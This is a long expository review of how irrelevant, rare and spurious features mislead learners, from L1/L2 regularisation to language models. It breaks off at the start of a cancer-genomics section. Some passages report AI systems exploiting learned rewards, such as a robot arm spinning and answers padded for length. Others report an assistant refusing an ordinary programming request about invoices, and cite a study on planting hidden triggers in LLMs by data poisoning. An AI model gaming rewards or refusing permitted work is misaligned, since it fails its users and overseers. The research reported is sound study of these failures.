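Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, studied how irrelevant features affect logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into the probability of a yes-or-no label. He proved that with an L1 penalty, as in the lasso, the number of examples needed to learn well grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. With an L2 penalty, as in ridge regression, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of irrelevant features, even if a single feature determines the label.

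Suppose the number of irrelevant features rises a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000. Its logarithm only doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2. If each method needed 50 examples at first, the L1 version would then need about 100 and the L2 version could need 5,000. These counts are only illustrative, because the theorems give growth rates without the constants.

The L2 result applies to every learner whose predictions stay the same when the feature axes are rotated. For example, a table of house sales might have two columns on the same scale, floor area and the last digit of the listing number, where only floor area affects the price. Replacing the columns with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, rotates the axes by 45 degrees. This loses no information and changes no distances between rows, but the price now depends on both columns.

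A model with weights of 2 and 0 on the original columns makes the same predictions as one with weights of √2 and √2 on the new ones. The sum of the squared weights is 4 in both cases, so the ridge penalty is unchanged and ridge makes the same predictions from either table. The sum of the absolute weights rises from 2 to 2.83, so the lasso penalty depends on which way the axes point. Lasso favours models that use few of the columns as the analyst recorded them, which helps if the analyst recorded something relevant in its own column.

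Ng's proof applies this invariance to the linear boundaries that are hardest to learn, which require a number of examples proportional to p, the number of features. Such a boundary may depend on every feature, but a rotation can align it with one axis, so that a single feature determines the label. A method that checks columns one at a time can then learn it easily. A rotation-invariant learner performs the same as before the rotation, so it still needs a number of examples proportional to p/ε to reach an error rate of ε.

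Counting the possibilities gives the same rates. A yes-or-no label gives at most one bit of information, so identifying one column takes at least 7 labels among 100 columns and 14 among 10,000. A rotation-invariant learner must identify a direction instead of a column. The number of clearly different directions grows exponentially with the number of columns, so the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of columns.

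According to Ng, rotation-invariant methods include support vector machines with most kernels, standard neural networks, and any method that first compresses the data with principal component analysis. Decision trees that split on one column at a time are not rotation-invariant, and neither are most feature selection methods.

He also ran simulations with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 features, only one of which was relevant. The L1 version's error rate stayed very low, while the L2 version's quickly approached 50%, which is no better than guessing. The L1 version also did clearly better when three features were relevant, and when every feature had some relevance but each had half the weight of the one before. It kept its advantage with 200 examples.

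The theorem describes a worst case, so a rotation-invariant learner won't necessarily fail on a wide table. The harm also depends on the scale of the irrelevant features. Ng points out that a support vector machine's performance depends on the gap between the classes divided by the overall spread of the data. Irrelevant features increase the spread without changing the gap, so a thousand of them with tiny values would do little damage.

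### Uninformative columns

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared neural networks with ensembles of decision trees on 45 real tabular datasets. A decision tree splits the examples using one column at a time, for instance by whether floor area exceeds 80 square metres. An ensemble combines the predictions of many trees. The tree ensembles performed better, and the researchers altered the tables to find out why.

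The researchers first ranked the columns in each table by their importance to a random forest, a common tree ensemble, and removed the least important. Another tree ensemble lost little accuracy when half the columns were removed. It did badly when trained on only the removed columns, so most of them were uninformative, not copies of better ones. Removing them narrowed the accuracy gap between the tree ensembles and a ResNet, a fairly simple neural network, while adding columns of random numbers widened it.

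In the removal test, a random forest chose which columns to drop, and it may have kept the ones that suit trees. The addition test doesn't have this weakness and supports the same conclusion. Noise accumulation from many small errors probably caused more of the harm than chance matches did, because the benchmark excluded tables with fewer than ten rows per column.

Randomly rotating the tables had an even larger effect. Only the Resnet kept its accuracy, and the tree ensembles fell below the neural networks, reversing the original ranking. Removing the less important half of the columns before rotating reduced the drops in accuracy. The trees' advantage therefore depended on individual columns being meaningful, as Ng's theorem would suggest.

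The FT-Transformer, a neural network that encodes each column separately before combining them, avoided much of the problem. It was less affected by uninformative columns than the Resnet was. Rotating the tables reduced its accuracy, so it was using the original columns.

### The same test on tabular foundation models

The 2022 ranking is now out of date. The strongest models on standard benchmarks are tabular foundation models, which are trained on a huge collection of tables. Given labelled rows from a new table, they predict the labels of its other rows without changing their weights.

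TabPFN v2, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, was trained on about 100 million synthetic tables, each generated by a random network of causes and effects. Some networks had disconnected parts, which produced columns unrelated to the label, so training rewarded the model for ignoring such columns. TabPFN v2 outperformed tree ensembles on the benchmark from 2022. Adding shuffled copies of real columns did little harm to its performance but worsened that of a simple neural network.

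Some models of this kind are less robust. Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, added up to seven useless columns for every original column in 42 real datasets. Each new column was a shuffled copy of a real one, so it had realistic values but no link to the label. At the highest ratio, the median loss in R², the share of variance explained, was 0.0014 for TabPFN v2 and 0.0713 for TabDPT, about 50 times as large. TabICL v2 and TabPFN v3 also held up well. Newer versions of TabDPT were less sensitive than older ones but still much more sensitive than TabPFN v2.

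One possible reason is that TabDPT represents a whole row as a single unit, while TabPFN v2 keeps a separate representation of every cell. The two models were also trained on different data, so Zhao and colleagues trained small models of each design on identical synthetic problems. The label was a weighted sum of 10 or 20 features plus noise, with nonzero weights on one feature, half of them or all of them.

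For these problems, the best possible prediction has an exact formula. Let c_j be the average product of feature j and the label across the training examples. The best estimate of that feature's weight is

λ × q_j × c_j

where λ shrinks every weight by the same factor and q_j is the probability, given the data, that feature j matters. If all features matter, every q_j is 1 and the model only has to shrink all the weights equally, much as ridge does. If only some matter, the model has to work out each q_j from the labels.

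The row-based model's error was higher by 0.34 times the average squared size of the ideal prediction when one feature out of 10 was relevant, and by 0.63 times when one out of 20 was. When all the features mattered, the designs did about equally well. This fits Ng's theorem, because the ideal prediction in that case depends only on inner products between rows, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Indifference to rotation therefore raises error when few features matter, but not in this problem when all of them do.

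A foundation model can sometimes replace an explicit sparse model. In tests reported in *TabPFN* (2025), the TabPFN model sometimes predicted better than the lasso, even on data that satisfied the lasso's assumptions.

Useful but redundant columns can also make a model harder to interpret, even when it stays accurate. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, gave TabPFN 1,500 synthetic examples with two informative features and up to 510 random ones. Its accuracy stayed high, but the test was fairly easy because the strongest chance correlation with 510 features and 1,500 examples is only about 0.09. They then replaced up to 128 of the random features with nonlinear functions of the informative ones. Accuracy again stayed high, but the model's attention, the internal weighting that controls how columns influence one another, spread to the new columns and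 became a worse guide to what determined the label. In some runs, an original informative feature was no longer among the two with the most attention.

### Thousands of columns

Robustness at a few hundred columns did not carry over to many thousands. *TabPFN-Wide* (Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models identified cancer subtypes in five datasets, each with a few hundred patients and 14,000 to 19,000 gene readings per patient. On AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, TabPFN v2 averaged 0.81 across the datasets, while XGBoost, a tree ensemble, averaged 0.96.

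Kolberg and colleagues then continued training TabPFN v2 on synthetic tables with up to 5,000 columns, made by adding noisy mixtures of existing columns to narrower tables. The resulting model averaged 0.97 on the cancer data and kept its accuracy on ordinary tables. The original model's limits on wide data evidently came from its training rather than its design.

A test on simulated genetic data isolated the effect of irrelevant columns more cleanly. The experimenters used a fixed set of genetic variants that affected the outcome and kept adding variants that did not. The retrained model and XGBoost lost the least accuracy. TabICL, another foundation model, soon did little better than guessing, and initial attempts to retrain it the same way failed. It is unclear whether its design or the training data was the cause.

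Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a model that handles tables of up to 6,000 columns, compared with 500 for TabPFN v2. Its developers included more wide tables in its synthetic training data. The model ranks first overall on BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes wide tables, where earlier foundation models had trailed carefully tuned conventional models.

The choice of columns can still matter a great deal. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested a model on a wide dataset of Amazon reviews, giving it 500 columns at a time. Choosing the columns by importance produced 66% less error than choosing them at random. Both methods used the same number of columns, so the difference comes from random selection leaving out useful columns, not from the width of the table.

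### Identifiers and other columns with many values

Decision trees are robust to many useless columns, but they are biased toward columns with many distinct values. A tree chooses each split by searching for the one that best separates the labels. A yes-or-no column offers one possible split, while a column of 100 different numbers offers 99 thresholds and a column of 20 categories can be divided into two groups in 524,287 ways. As with a search through many features, having more candidate splits makes it more likely that one will match the labels well by chance.

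Suppose 100 examples have coin-flip labels, and a column divides them evenly into 20 categories of five. The tree can put the categories with mostly positive labels on one side of a split and the rest on the other. On average, about 69% of the labels on the first side will be positive, compared with 31% on the other, even though the column is unrelated to the labels. The table gives the average share of label variance that the best split explains.

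| Unrelated column | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20 categories | 14% | 1.3% |
| Unique identifier, treated as categories | 100% | 100% |

More data soon fixes the problem for a feature with 20 categories, because each category gets more examples, but not for a unique identifier, because each new example has a new value. A tree that treats the identifier as a number usually can't separate the labels in one split, but it can keep splitting until each example is in its own leaf.

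This also distorts a common measure of a column's importance, which adds up how much its splits improved the fit to the training data. An identifier can score highly just by helping the tree memorise examples. A better check is to shuffle the column's values among held-back examples and measure how much the error rises. If the tree used the column only to memorise, the error should hardly change. Analysts can also drop identifiers, require each final group to contain many examples, or choose splits with a test that accounts for the number of candidates.

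The held-back check can miss identifiers that carry real but incidental information. If an agency numbers its listings in order and prices are rising, higher numbers will tend to have higher prices. Shuffling the numbers among held-back sales from the same years as the training data will increase the error, so the column will look important. The model may still fail on next year's sales, because their listing numbers are all outside the range it was trained on.

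Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded categorical columns with more than 20 values from their benchmark, so their results provide little evidence about how trees handle such columns. Earlier foundation models had difficulty with them. To help with this, Prior Labs changed TabPFN-3.5 to encode each number using sine and cosine waves of several frequencies, which makes the numerical codes for different categories easier to tell apart.

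### Rewards learned from preferences

A model that relies on a misleading feature in a table makes bad predictions, and the same mistake in a reward function can become a goal for the system trained with it. A reward function scores behaviour, and reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that scores highly. Writing a good reward function by hand is often difficult, so developers may learn one from human preferences. People compare pairs of behaviours, and a model learns to give the preferred one a higher score.

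The usual formula makes the probability that someone prefers behaviour B to behaviour A

e^(r(B)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

where r is the total reward for a behaviour. If B scores 3 and A scores 1, the predicted probability is 88%. Training adjusts the reward function to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this on simulated robots. In Reacher, an arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The experimenters generated preferences from a known true reward, so they could check what the learned reward had missed. The table shows results from 52,326 comparisons.

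| Task | Correct predictions on held-back preferences | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward function gave the unsuccessful policy a higher score than the successful one, so the failures did not come from a poor search for high-scoring behaviour. In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. In Feeding, the robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the person's head, and in Itch Scratching it turned the end of its arm in circles.

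The spinning shows how a weak correlation can do a lot of damage. Fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the learned reward function gave speed a small positive weight. This weight had little effect on the preferences the function had to predict. Suppose the weight is 0.1 and speeds in the training data reach 5, so that speed adds at most 0.5 to the score at any moment. An arm that learns to spin at a speed of 200 gets 20 from speed alone. The search for a high score creates the distribution shift by moving towards behaviour that the reward function scores too highly.

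### Removing the distractors

Eight of the 13 inputs to Reacher's reward function, including the joint angles and speeds, had no effect on the true reward. Tien and colleagues removed these distractors a few at a time, using 7,140 comparisons. The resulting policy got worse almost linearly with the number of distractors left in, and removing all of them greatly improved it.

Removing the distractors also slightly raised accuracy on held-back preferences, so the data contained some evidence that these inputs were misleading. But higher accuracy did not reliably lead to better behaviour. In a related experiment with errors in the preferences, a reward function with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than one with 98.5%.

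Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the main problem involved a core feature, the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth. The robot needed to minimise the distance between them. In most training examples the spoon approached from the front, so the difference usually had the same sign. The learned function rewarded moving the difference further in one direction, even after the spoon had passed the mouth. Dropping the feature would have removed information that the task required.

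Tien and colleagues did not test a sparse reward function, but they removed every distractor by hand, which shows the most that perfect feature selection could achieve. Such selection would help a lot in Reacher but not in Feeding. In Itch Scratching, the policy still failed after the distractors were removed, even with more data and a larger network. Performance improved sharply when they added a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched successfully. The network's inputs already included the measurements needed to compute this, but the network had not learned to combine them.

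Removing inputs can also be harmful. In a separate Feeding experiment, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward function's inputs left out some of the features that determined the true reward, including what happened to the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. The 97.3% success rate is well above the 60.3% in the main experiment, so results on this task also depend heavily on the training setup.

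More comparisons helped unevenly. The table shows success rates for policies trained on the learned rewards.

| Comparisons | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 4.0% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| 7,140 | 5.3% | 43.7% | 0.3% |
| 52,326 | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |

In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, more data largely corrected the learned reward. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs. Larger networks steadily improved results only in Feeding with the largest dataset, and they made results worse with the smallest datasets.

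Another idea is to penalise behaviour that differs from the training data. Tien and colleagues tried this with a second network that estimated the difference, but performance got worse because the policy could exploit errors in both networks. It would make more sense to collect new preferences about the behaviour that the policy produces. People could then compare a spinning arm with one that reaches the target, and training on those comparisons could lower the reward for spinning.

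### Extra information in imitation

In 2019, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine found that giving more information to a model that learns by imitation can also make its behaviour worse, a problem they called causal misidentification. Their example is a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model with the light as an input can predict braking accurately from it, without using any information about pedestrians. But when the model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so it may never brake.

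Hiding the dashboard would remove this shortcut, but adding more recordings of the same kind would not. The light helps a model predict what the driver is doing, but doesn't help it decide what to do next. Letting the model drive, or asking an expert what to do in the situations it gets into, can reveal this difference.

### Length and style in language-model rewards

Developers also train language models on rewards learned from people's preferences between written answers. A reward model reads the whole text, so it can pick up length, formatting and tone along with accuracy, and no one can delete these extra inputs like columns in a table. If thorough answers tend to be both better and longer, length will predict people's choices even if they don't value length itself.

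Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of comparisons. A reward model that only counted words would predict 70% of the choices correctly, and a language model trained to maximise that reward could improve its score by padding its answers. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because they would contain the same incidental correlation.

Comparing answers of equal length would show how well the reward model scores qualities other than length. Pairs in which the shorter answer is better would test whether the model relies on length, and adding such pairs to the training data would make length a less useful shortcut. Penalizing length is a cruder solution, because some questions need long answers. Length, like the signed distance in Feeding, can be relevant to the task, but a model can still learn the wrong relationship from it.

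## Text classifiers and rare words

A simple text classifier has one feature for each word in its vocabulary, equal to 1 if a document contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. Most documents lack most words, so these features are sparse. Chance can make a useless dense feature look slightly predictive, but it can make a useless rare word look perfectly predictive, because the few training documents that contain the word may all have the same label.

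### Perfect matches by chance

Suppose half the reviews in a collection are positive and half are negative, and k of them contain a word that has nothing to do with the verdict. Each of these reviews after the first has an even chance of being in the same class as the first, so the probability that all k fall in one class is 2^(1−k). The table applies this formula to 20,000 such words.

| Reviews containing each word (k) | Probability that all are in one class | Expected number of such words |
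|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1,250 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 39 |
| 20 | 1/524,288 | 0.04 |

With 10,000 reviews and 20,000 dense noise features, the largest chance correlation with the labels would be about 0.04. A yes-or-no feature with that correlation that splits the reviews evenly predicts only 52% of the labels correctly. A word found in five reviews, all positive, matches the label perfectly in those five. But its correlation with the labels across all 10,000 reviews is even smaller, about 0.02, because it can't separate positive from negative reviews among the other 9,995.

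Adding documents breaks a word's accidental match with a label when the word turns up again under a different label, but new documents also bring new words. In most large collections of text, around half of the distinct words occur only once. The chance that a word matches a label perfectly by accident depends on how many documents contain the word, so a larger collection can have more of these matches than a smaller one.

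A rare word that matches a label by chance affects predictions only for the few documents that contain it, but there can be thousands of such words, and several may appear in the same new review. A word found in only one review also lets a linear model memorise that review, much as a unique identifier lets a decision tree memorise an example.

### Competency problems

Common words can mislead a classifier too, for reasons other than chance. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. "Amazing" usually accompanies praise in film reviews, but it can be negated or sarcastic, so a competent reader doesn't judge a review by that word alone. The paper defines a competency problem as a task in which each word by itself leaves all labels equally likely.

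Real datasets depart from this ideal because people's habits shape them. Gardner and colleagues model the process as a person drawing examples from an unbiased pool and rejecting some of those in which a certain word appears with a negative label. If the person rejects a fraction r of them, the share of examples with the word that are labeled positive becomes 1/(2 − r), or 67% when r = 0.5. More data only makes this incidental correlation easier to detect.

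Their test for such words compares the observed share of a label with the expected share:

z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/k)

Here p̂ is the share of the word's k occurrences that have the label, and p0 is the share expected if the word is uninformative. They applied the test to SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). The three labels are equally common, so p0 is 1/3. Because they tested 28,000 words, they divided their 1% significance level by that number, which puts the threshold for z at about 5.

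A word that always has the same label gets z = √(2k), so it has to occur at least 13 times to pass. A word seen only five times is therefore excluded, even if it always has the same label. Earlier studies ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which in a balanced dataset is equivalent to ranking them by p̂. Words seen once then rank at the top unless the analyst sets an arbitrary minimum count.

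For common words, the test detects much smaller imbalances. It flags a word that occurs 10,000 times if 36% of its occurrences have the same label. It flagged a very large number of words in SNLI, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "near". "Nobody" is an extreme case. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, count 2,368 training examples with "nobody" that are contradictions and only 13 that are not. People wrote the second sentence of each example from a photo caption, and saying that nobody is there is an easy way to contradict a caption.

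Gardner and colleagues then checked whether trained models had picked up these correlations. They gave a model a single word, with the other sentence left blank, and recorded the probability it assigned to each label. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it with the 50 least strongly associated. On SNLI, the difference in probability was 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a similar task with about a hundredth of the data, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. One-word inputs are unnatural, so these numbers may not reflect how much the words matter in full sentences.

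### Which correlations are harmful

Calling all single-word correlations spurious ignores important differences between words. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives the example of a review that calls a pizza amazing. If the reviewers in a dataset happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive reviews. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" would usually leave the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" would make it negative. It is also much easier to imagine a group of reviewers who dislike pizza than one that uses "amazing" as an insult.

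Eisenstein separates two properties that people tend to conflate when they call a feature "spurious". A word is informative if its presence changes the probability of a label. A label is invariant to a word if changing the word would not change the label. "Pizza" is spurious in the sense used here because it is informative even though the label is invariant to it. "Amazing" is informative because it helps determine the label.

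He also shows that a word would rarely be uninformative. Suppose each review is one sentence with a positive or negative adjective, and 10% of sentences in each class use negation, as in "isn't delicious". Positive adjectives then appear in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, so they predict the label well. Both the adjectives and the negations would be uninformative only if reviewers negated exactly half of the sentences in each class. A richer grammar adds more such conditions, and real text will almost never meet them all.

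A statistical test can flag suspicious correlations, but someone who knows the task has to decide which are harmful. Gardner and colleagues faced this problem in a task about whether a phrase belongs with a verb or a noun, as in eating spaghetti "with forks" or "with meatballs". The combination of "have" and "of" nearly always had the same answer, but they did not count it as an artefact because it reflects how English works. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that some words that models misuse are necessary to determine the label. A model should not ignore such words, and nobody should expect them to be uninformative.

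### Balancing the data

Dataset balancing aims to keep word correlations from misleading models by adding, removing or reweighting examples until each word is equally common under every label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this either leaves misleading correlations in place or removes what the model should learn. Their toy training set has four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears once under each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the four pairs. It would then have to guess at "good", and it would get "not very good" wrong because it has learned that "very good" is positive.

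Balancing the pairs as well would mean adding each phrase again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn. The same happens in any dataset if the curator balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest document. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would be useful.

They also argue that some of these correlations are worth keeping. Text leaves a lot unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with defaults, such as the assumption that people are usually happy to receive a gift. A model without such defaults would understand less. They would rather train models on richer contexts such as negation and sarcasm, let models decline to answer when the text is ambiguous, and use fewer task-specific training examples. However, they do want to discourage defaults based on social stereotypes.

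Serrano and colleagues reweighted the examples in several datasets to balance the labels for thousands of words at once, using every word that occurred at least 100 times. The table shows how far a feature's label shares are from balanced, on average, for single words and for a sample of 200 pairs of adjacent words. QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP asks whether two questions are duplicates.

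| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

Balancing the words made the pairs less balanced, and the trained models stayed biased. On SNLI and QQP, they did better on examples where a word had its usual label than on the exceptions, by far more than chance would explain. Small networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data showed the same bias, so pretraining did not cause all of it.

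Reweighting also can't add variety to the data. To balance "nobody" exactly, the 13 exceptions would have to carry two-thirds of the word's total weight, so each would count about 360 times as much as a contradiction. A large model can fit the reweighted data by memorising those 13 sentences.

Editing examples adds variety, but only some kinds of edits make words more balanced between labels. Gardner and colleagues looked at yes-or-no questions and film reviews that people had changed slightly and labelled again. The edits to the questions flipped the answer a little under half the time, and almost every word in the edited questions was close to balanced. The edits to the reviews always flipped the label, and the words stayed about as unbalanced as before. This fits their theory, which recommends flipping the label about half the time, whichever words change.

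### How few examples it takes

Thousands of training examples support the "nobody" correlation. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested how few examples a network needs to learn a spurious correlation. They used images, with an added pattern in place of a rare word. In three standard datasets, each with ten classes and 50,000 or 60,000 training images, they added a fixed pattern to a few images of one class. The patterns included small shapes and faint or strong random noise over the whole image. After training, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of the target class by more than 10 percentage points.

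One to three images altered with the strongest noise pattern were enough to raise that count significantly in all three datasets. Small, local patterns generally had less effect. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so a normal test would not have revealed the problem. Accuracy on images with the pattern began to fall further once the training set contained 10 to 100 altered images.

A linear model shows why so few examples can be enough. Each training step changes a feature's weight in proportion to the feature's value, so a step on an altered image also gives weight to the pattern. No other training image contains the pattern, so steps on those images don't reverse the change. A strong pattern gains weight faster than a faint one.

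The effect also occurred with natural patterns, though less reliably. Yang and colleagues used about 56,000 photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as autumn or grass. They removed every training photograph with a given setting and then put back a few from one class. In five of nine trials, putting back ten photographs significantly increased how often the network assigned other objects in that setting to that class. This is a hard test because the network saw no counterexamples. A rare word in a real text collection may also appear in only one class.

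### Large language models

Something similar happens when a large language model learns a new text. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. Each text ended in one of 12 keywords. After learning a text in which vermilion was the colour of joy, a model also described polluted water and human skin as vermilion. Three presentations of a text, spread among other training data, were enough to produce this effect, which was mostly confined to questions on the same theme, such as colours.

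The keyword's probability before training best predicted whether it would spill over into other contexts. If the model had given it a probability below about one in 1,000, the keyword tended to spill over, and above that it hardly did. Rewriting the text to lead up to the keyword more gradually reduced the spillover by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the small Gemma and Llama models. Discarding the largest 8% of weight changes reduced the spillover by 96% in PaLM 2, and the model still learned the text. Sun and colleagues do not know why discarding these changes works.

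The number of examples seems to matter more than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that planting a hidden trigger took about the same number of poisoned documents in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest models trained on far more text.

Commercial assistants also learn accidental patterns. Developers fine-tune these models on many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and incidental features of a dataset can become cues for that behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that mentioned invoices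 and vouchers.

Murray and colleagues found such cases with an automated search that favours the kinds of prompt that have already caused failures. Of the 75 prompts it produced for each model, 52% led Haiku 4.5 to contradict the user wrongly, compared with 23% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure how easily the search finds failures, not how often users encounter them. Rewording the prompts typically left failure rates in the tens of percent, so the failures were not one-off accidents. Because Tülu 3's developers published its training data, the researchers could trace many of its failures to patterns in those data.

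General models have this problem even without task-specific training. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) tested models that extract facts about patients from medical notes. When a note mentioned drinking, a Llama model with 70 billion weights, given no examples of the task, wrongly reported drug use in 66% of cases. Asking it to reason step by step lowered this to 34%, and warning it not to assume drug use lowered it to 41%. The model probably learned the correlation in its earlier training, since drinking and drug use often appear together in text.

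Language models can also help find shortcuts. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes recurring patterns that should not matter to the task, writing each as a rule that a computer can check. A second model then edits texts to test whether the pattern changes the classifier's predictions. This follows Eisenstein's advice fairly closely, with the language model supplying the knowledge of the task.

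### Why rare examples can be necessary

A classifier that ignored everything it had seen only once would avoid many of these errors but do worse on rare cases. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photos of different species from different angles, all labelled "bird". If many subpopulations are rare, a training set will contain only one example from each of thousands of them.

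Some of these single examples come from subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/n. Similar examples are likely to appear again, so memorizing their labels improves accuracy. Others are outliers that will almost never recur, and memorizing them doesn't help. Since one example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, the best policy is to fit both, because fitting an outlier does little harm and missing a recurring case does more.

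Feldman calls a label memorised if the model gets it right when the example is in the training set but probably would not otherwise. He calculates how much error a learner adds by not memorising, using 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation. These subpopulations have an average frequency of 0.47/n, where n is the number of examples, so together they make up about 8% of future cases. With ten equally common classes, a learner that ignored these examples would still guess a tenth of those cases correctly, so its error would be about 7 percentage points above the best possible error of 15%.

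Differential privacy is a training method that limits the influence of any single example. Feldman cites a comparison on photographs of house numbers in which it reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7%. Yang and colleagues point out that the method provably prevents a network from learning rare spurious patterns. It does so by limiting what the network learns from all rare examples, including useful ones.

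The argument assumes that the learner cannot work out a rare example's label from the other examples, and that every member of a subpopulation has the same label. Yang and colleagues' patterns break the second assumption, because the pattern that appeared with one class in training later appears with other classes. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* also cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

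*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) shows that memorisation can keep a model relying on a spurious feature. The model can use the feature for most examples and memorise the exceptions, so its training error reaches zero before it learns a better rule. On SNLI, a model could treat "nobody" as a sign of contradiction and memorise the 13 examples that contain the word but have other labels.

### What each remedy assumes

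The usual remedies for rare words rest on different assumptions. A minimum count drops every word found in fewer than, say, ten documents, on the assumption that such words are not worth keeping. Smoothing adds a constant to a word's count in each class, which treats the word as roughly neutral without evidence to the contrary. The table shows the odds in favour of a positive review that each method assigns to two words.

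| Method | Word in 5 reviews, all positive | Word in 600 reviews, 500 of them positive |
|---|---|---|
| None | certain | 5 to 1 |
| Minimum count of 10 | dropped | 5 to 1 |
| Add 1 to each count | 6 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Add 10 to each count | 1.5 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 |

Adding 1, a common default, still leaves the rare word with more influence than the well-supported one. Adding 10 corrects this, but it would weaken an informative rare word, such as "unwatchable", just as much.

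Penalties have a similar effect. Suppose k documents contain a word, and each has a label 1 higher than the rest of a linear model predicts. If only that word's weight is fitted, ridge regression sets it to k/(k + λ). With λ = 10, that is 0.33 for a word in five documents and 0.98 for a word in 500. The lasso sets the weight to 1 − λ/(2k), or to zero if that is negative, so with λ = 20 it drops every such word found in ten documents or fewer. Rescaling all the features to have the same variance, a routine step with dense data, removes ridge's stronger shrinkage of rare words' weights, because it makes a rare word's value very large whenever the word appears. In Yang and colleagues' networks, an L2 penalty reduced the effect of the rare patterns but did not eliminate it.

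Pretrained embeddings replace each word with a dense vector of a few hundred numbers learned from a much larger body of text, so words used in similar ways get similar vectors. A classifier that has seen "soporific" once can treat it much like "boring", which weakens Feldman's assumption that nothing else in the data reveals the word's label. This relies on similarly used words having similar effects on the label, which can fail for opposites such as "good" and "bad" because they often appear in the same contexts.

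Pretraining seems to help with some word biases but not others. On QNLI, Serrano and colleagues found only weak evidence of bias in a large pretrained model and very strong evidence in small networks trained from scratch, although the models also differed in size and design. On SNLI and QQP, the pretrained model was clearly biased as well. In SNLI, for example, "nobody" nearly always signals a contradiction, and a model can learn this correlation even if pretraining has already captured the word's meaning.

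## Cancer prediction from gene activity and microbial DNA

Almost every gene gives an informative reading in every tumour, and thousands of those readings rise and fall together, so gene activity data is dense and strongly correlated. Counts of microbial DNA in tumours are mostly zero, like word counts in documents. Researchers have drawn wrong conclusions about cancer from both kinds of data, but chance correlation was not the main reason in either case.

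### Random genes that predict survival

A gene signature is a list of genes whose combined activity is supposed to reveal something about a tumour. Researchers often derive one from cells or mice, for example by switching off a suspected cancer mechanism and recording which genes respond. They then check whether patients whose tumours show the same pattern of gene activity die sooner. If so, the researchers conclude that the mechanism matters in human cancer.

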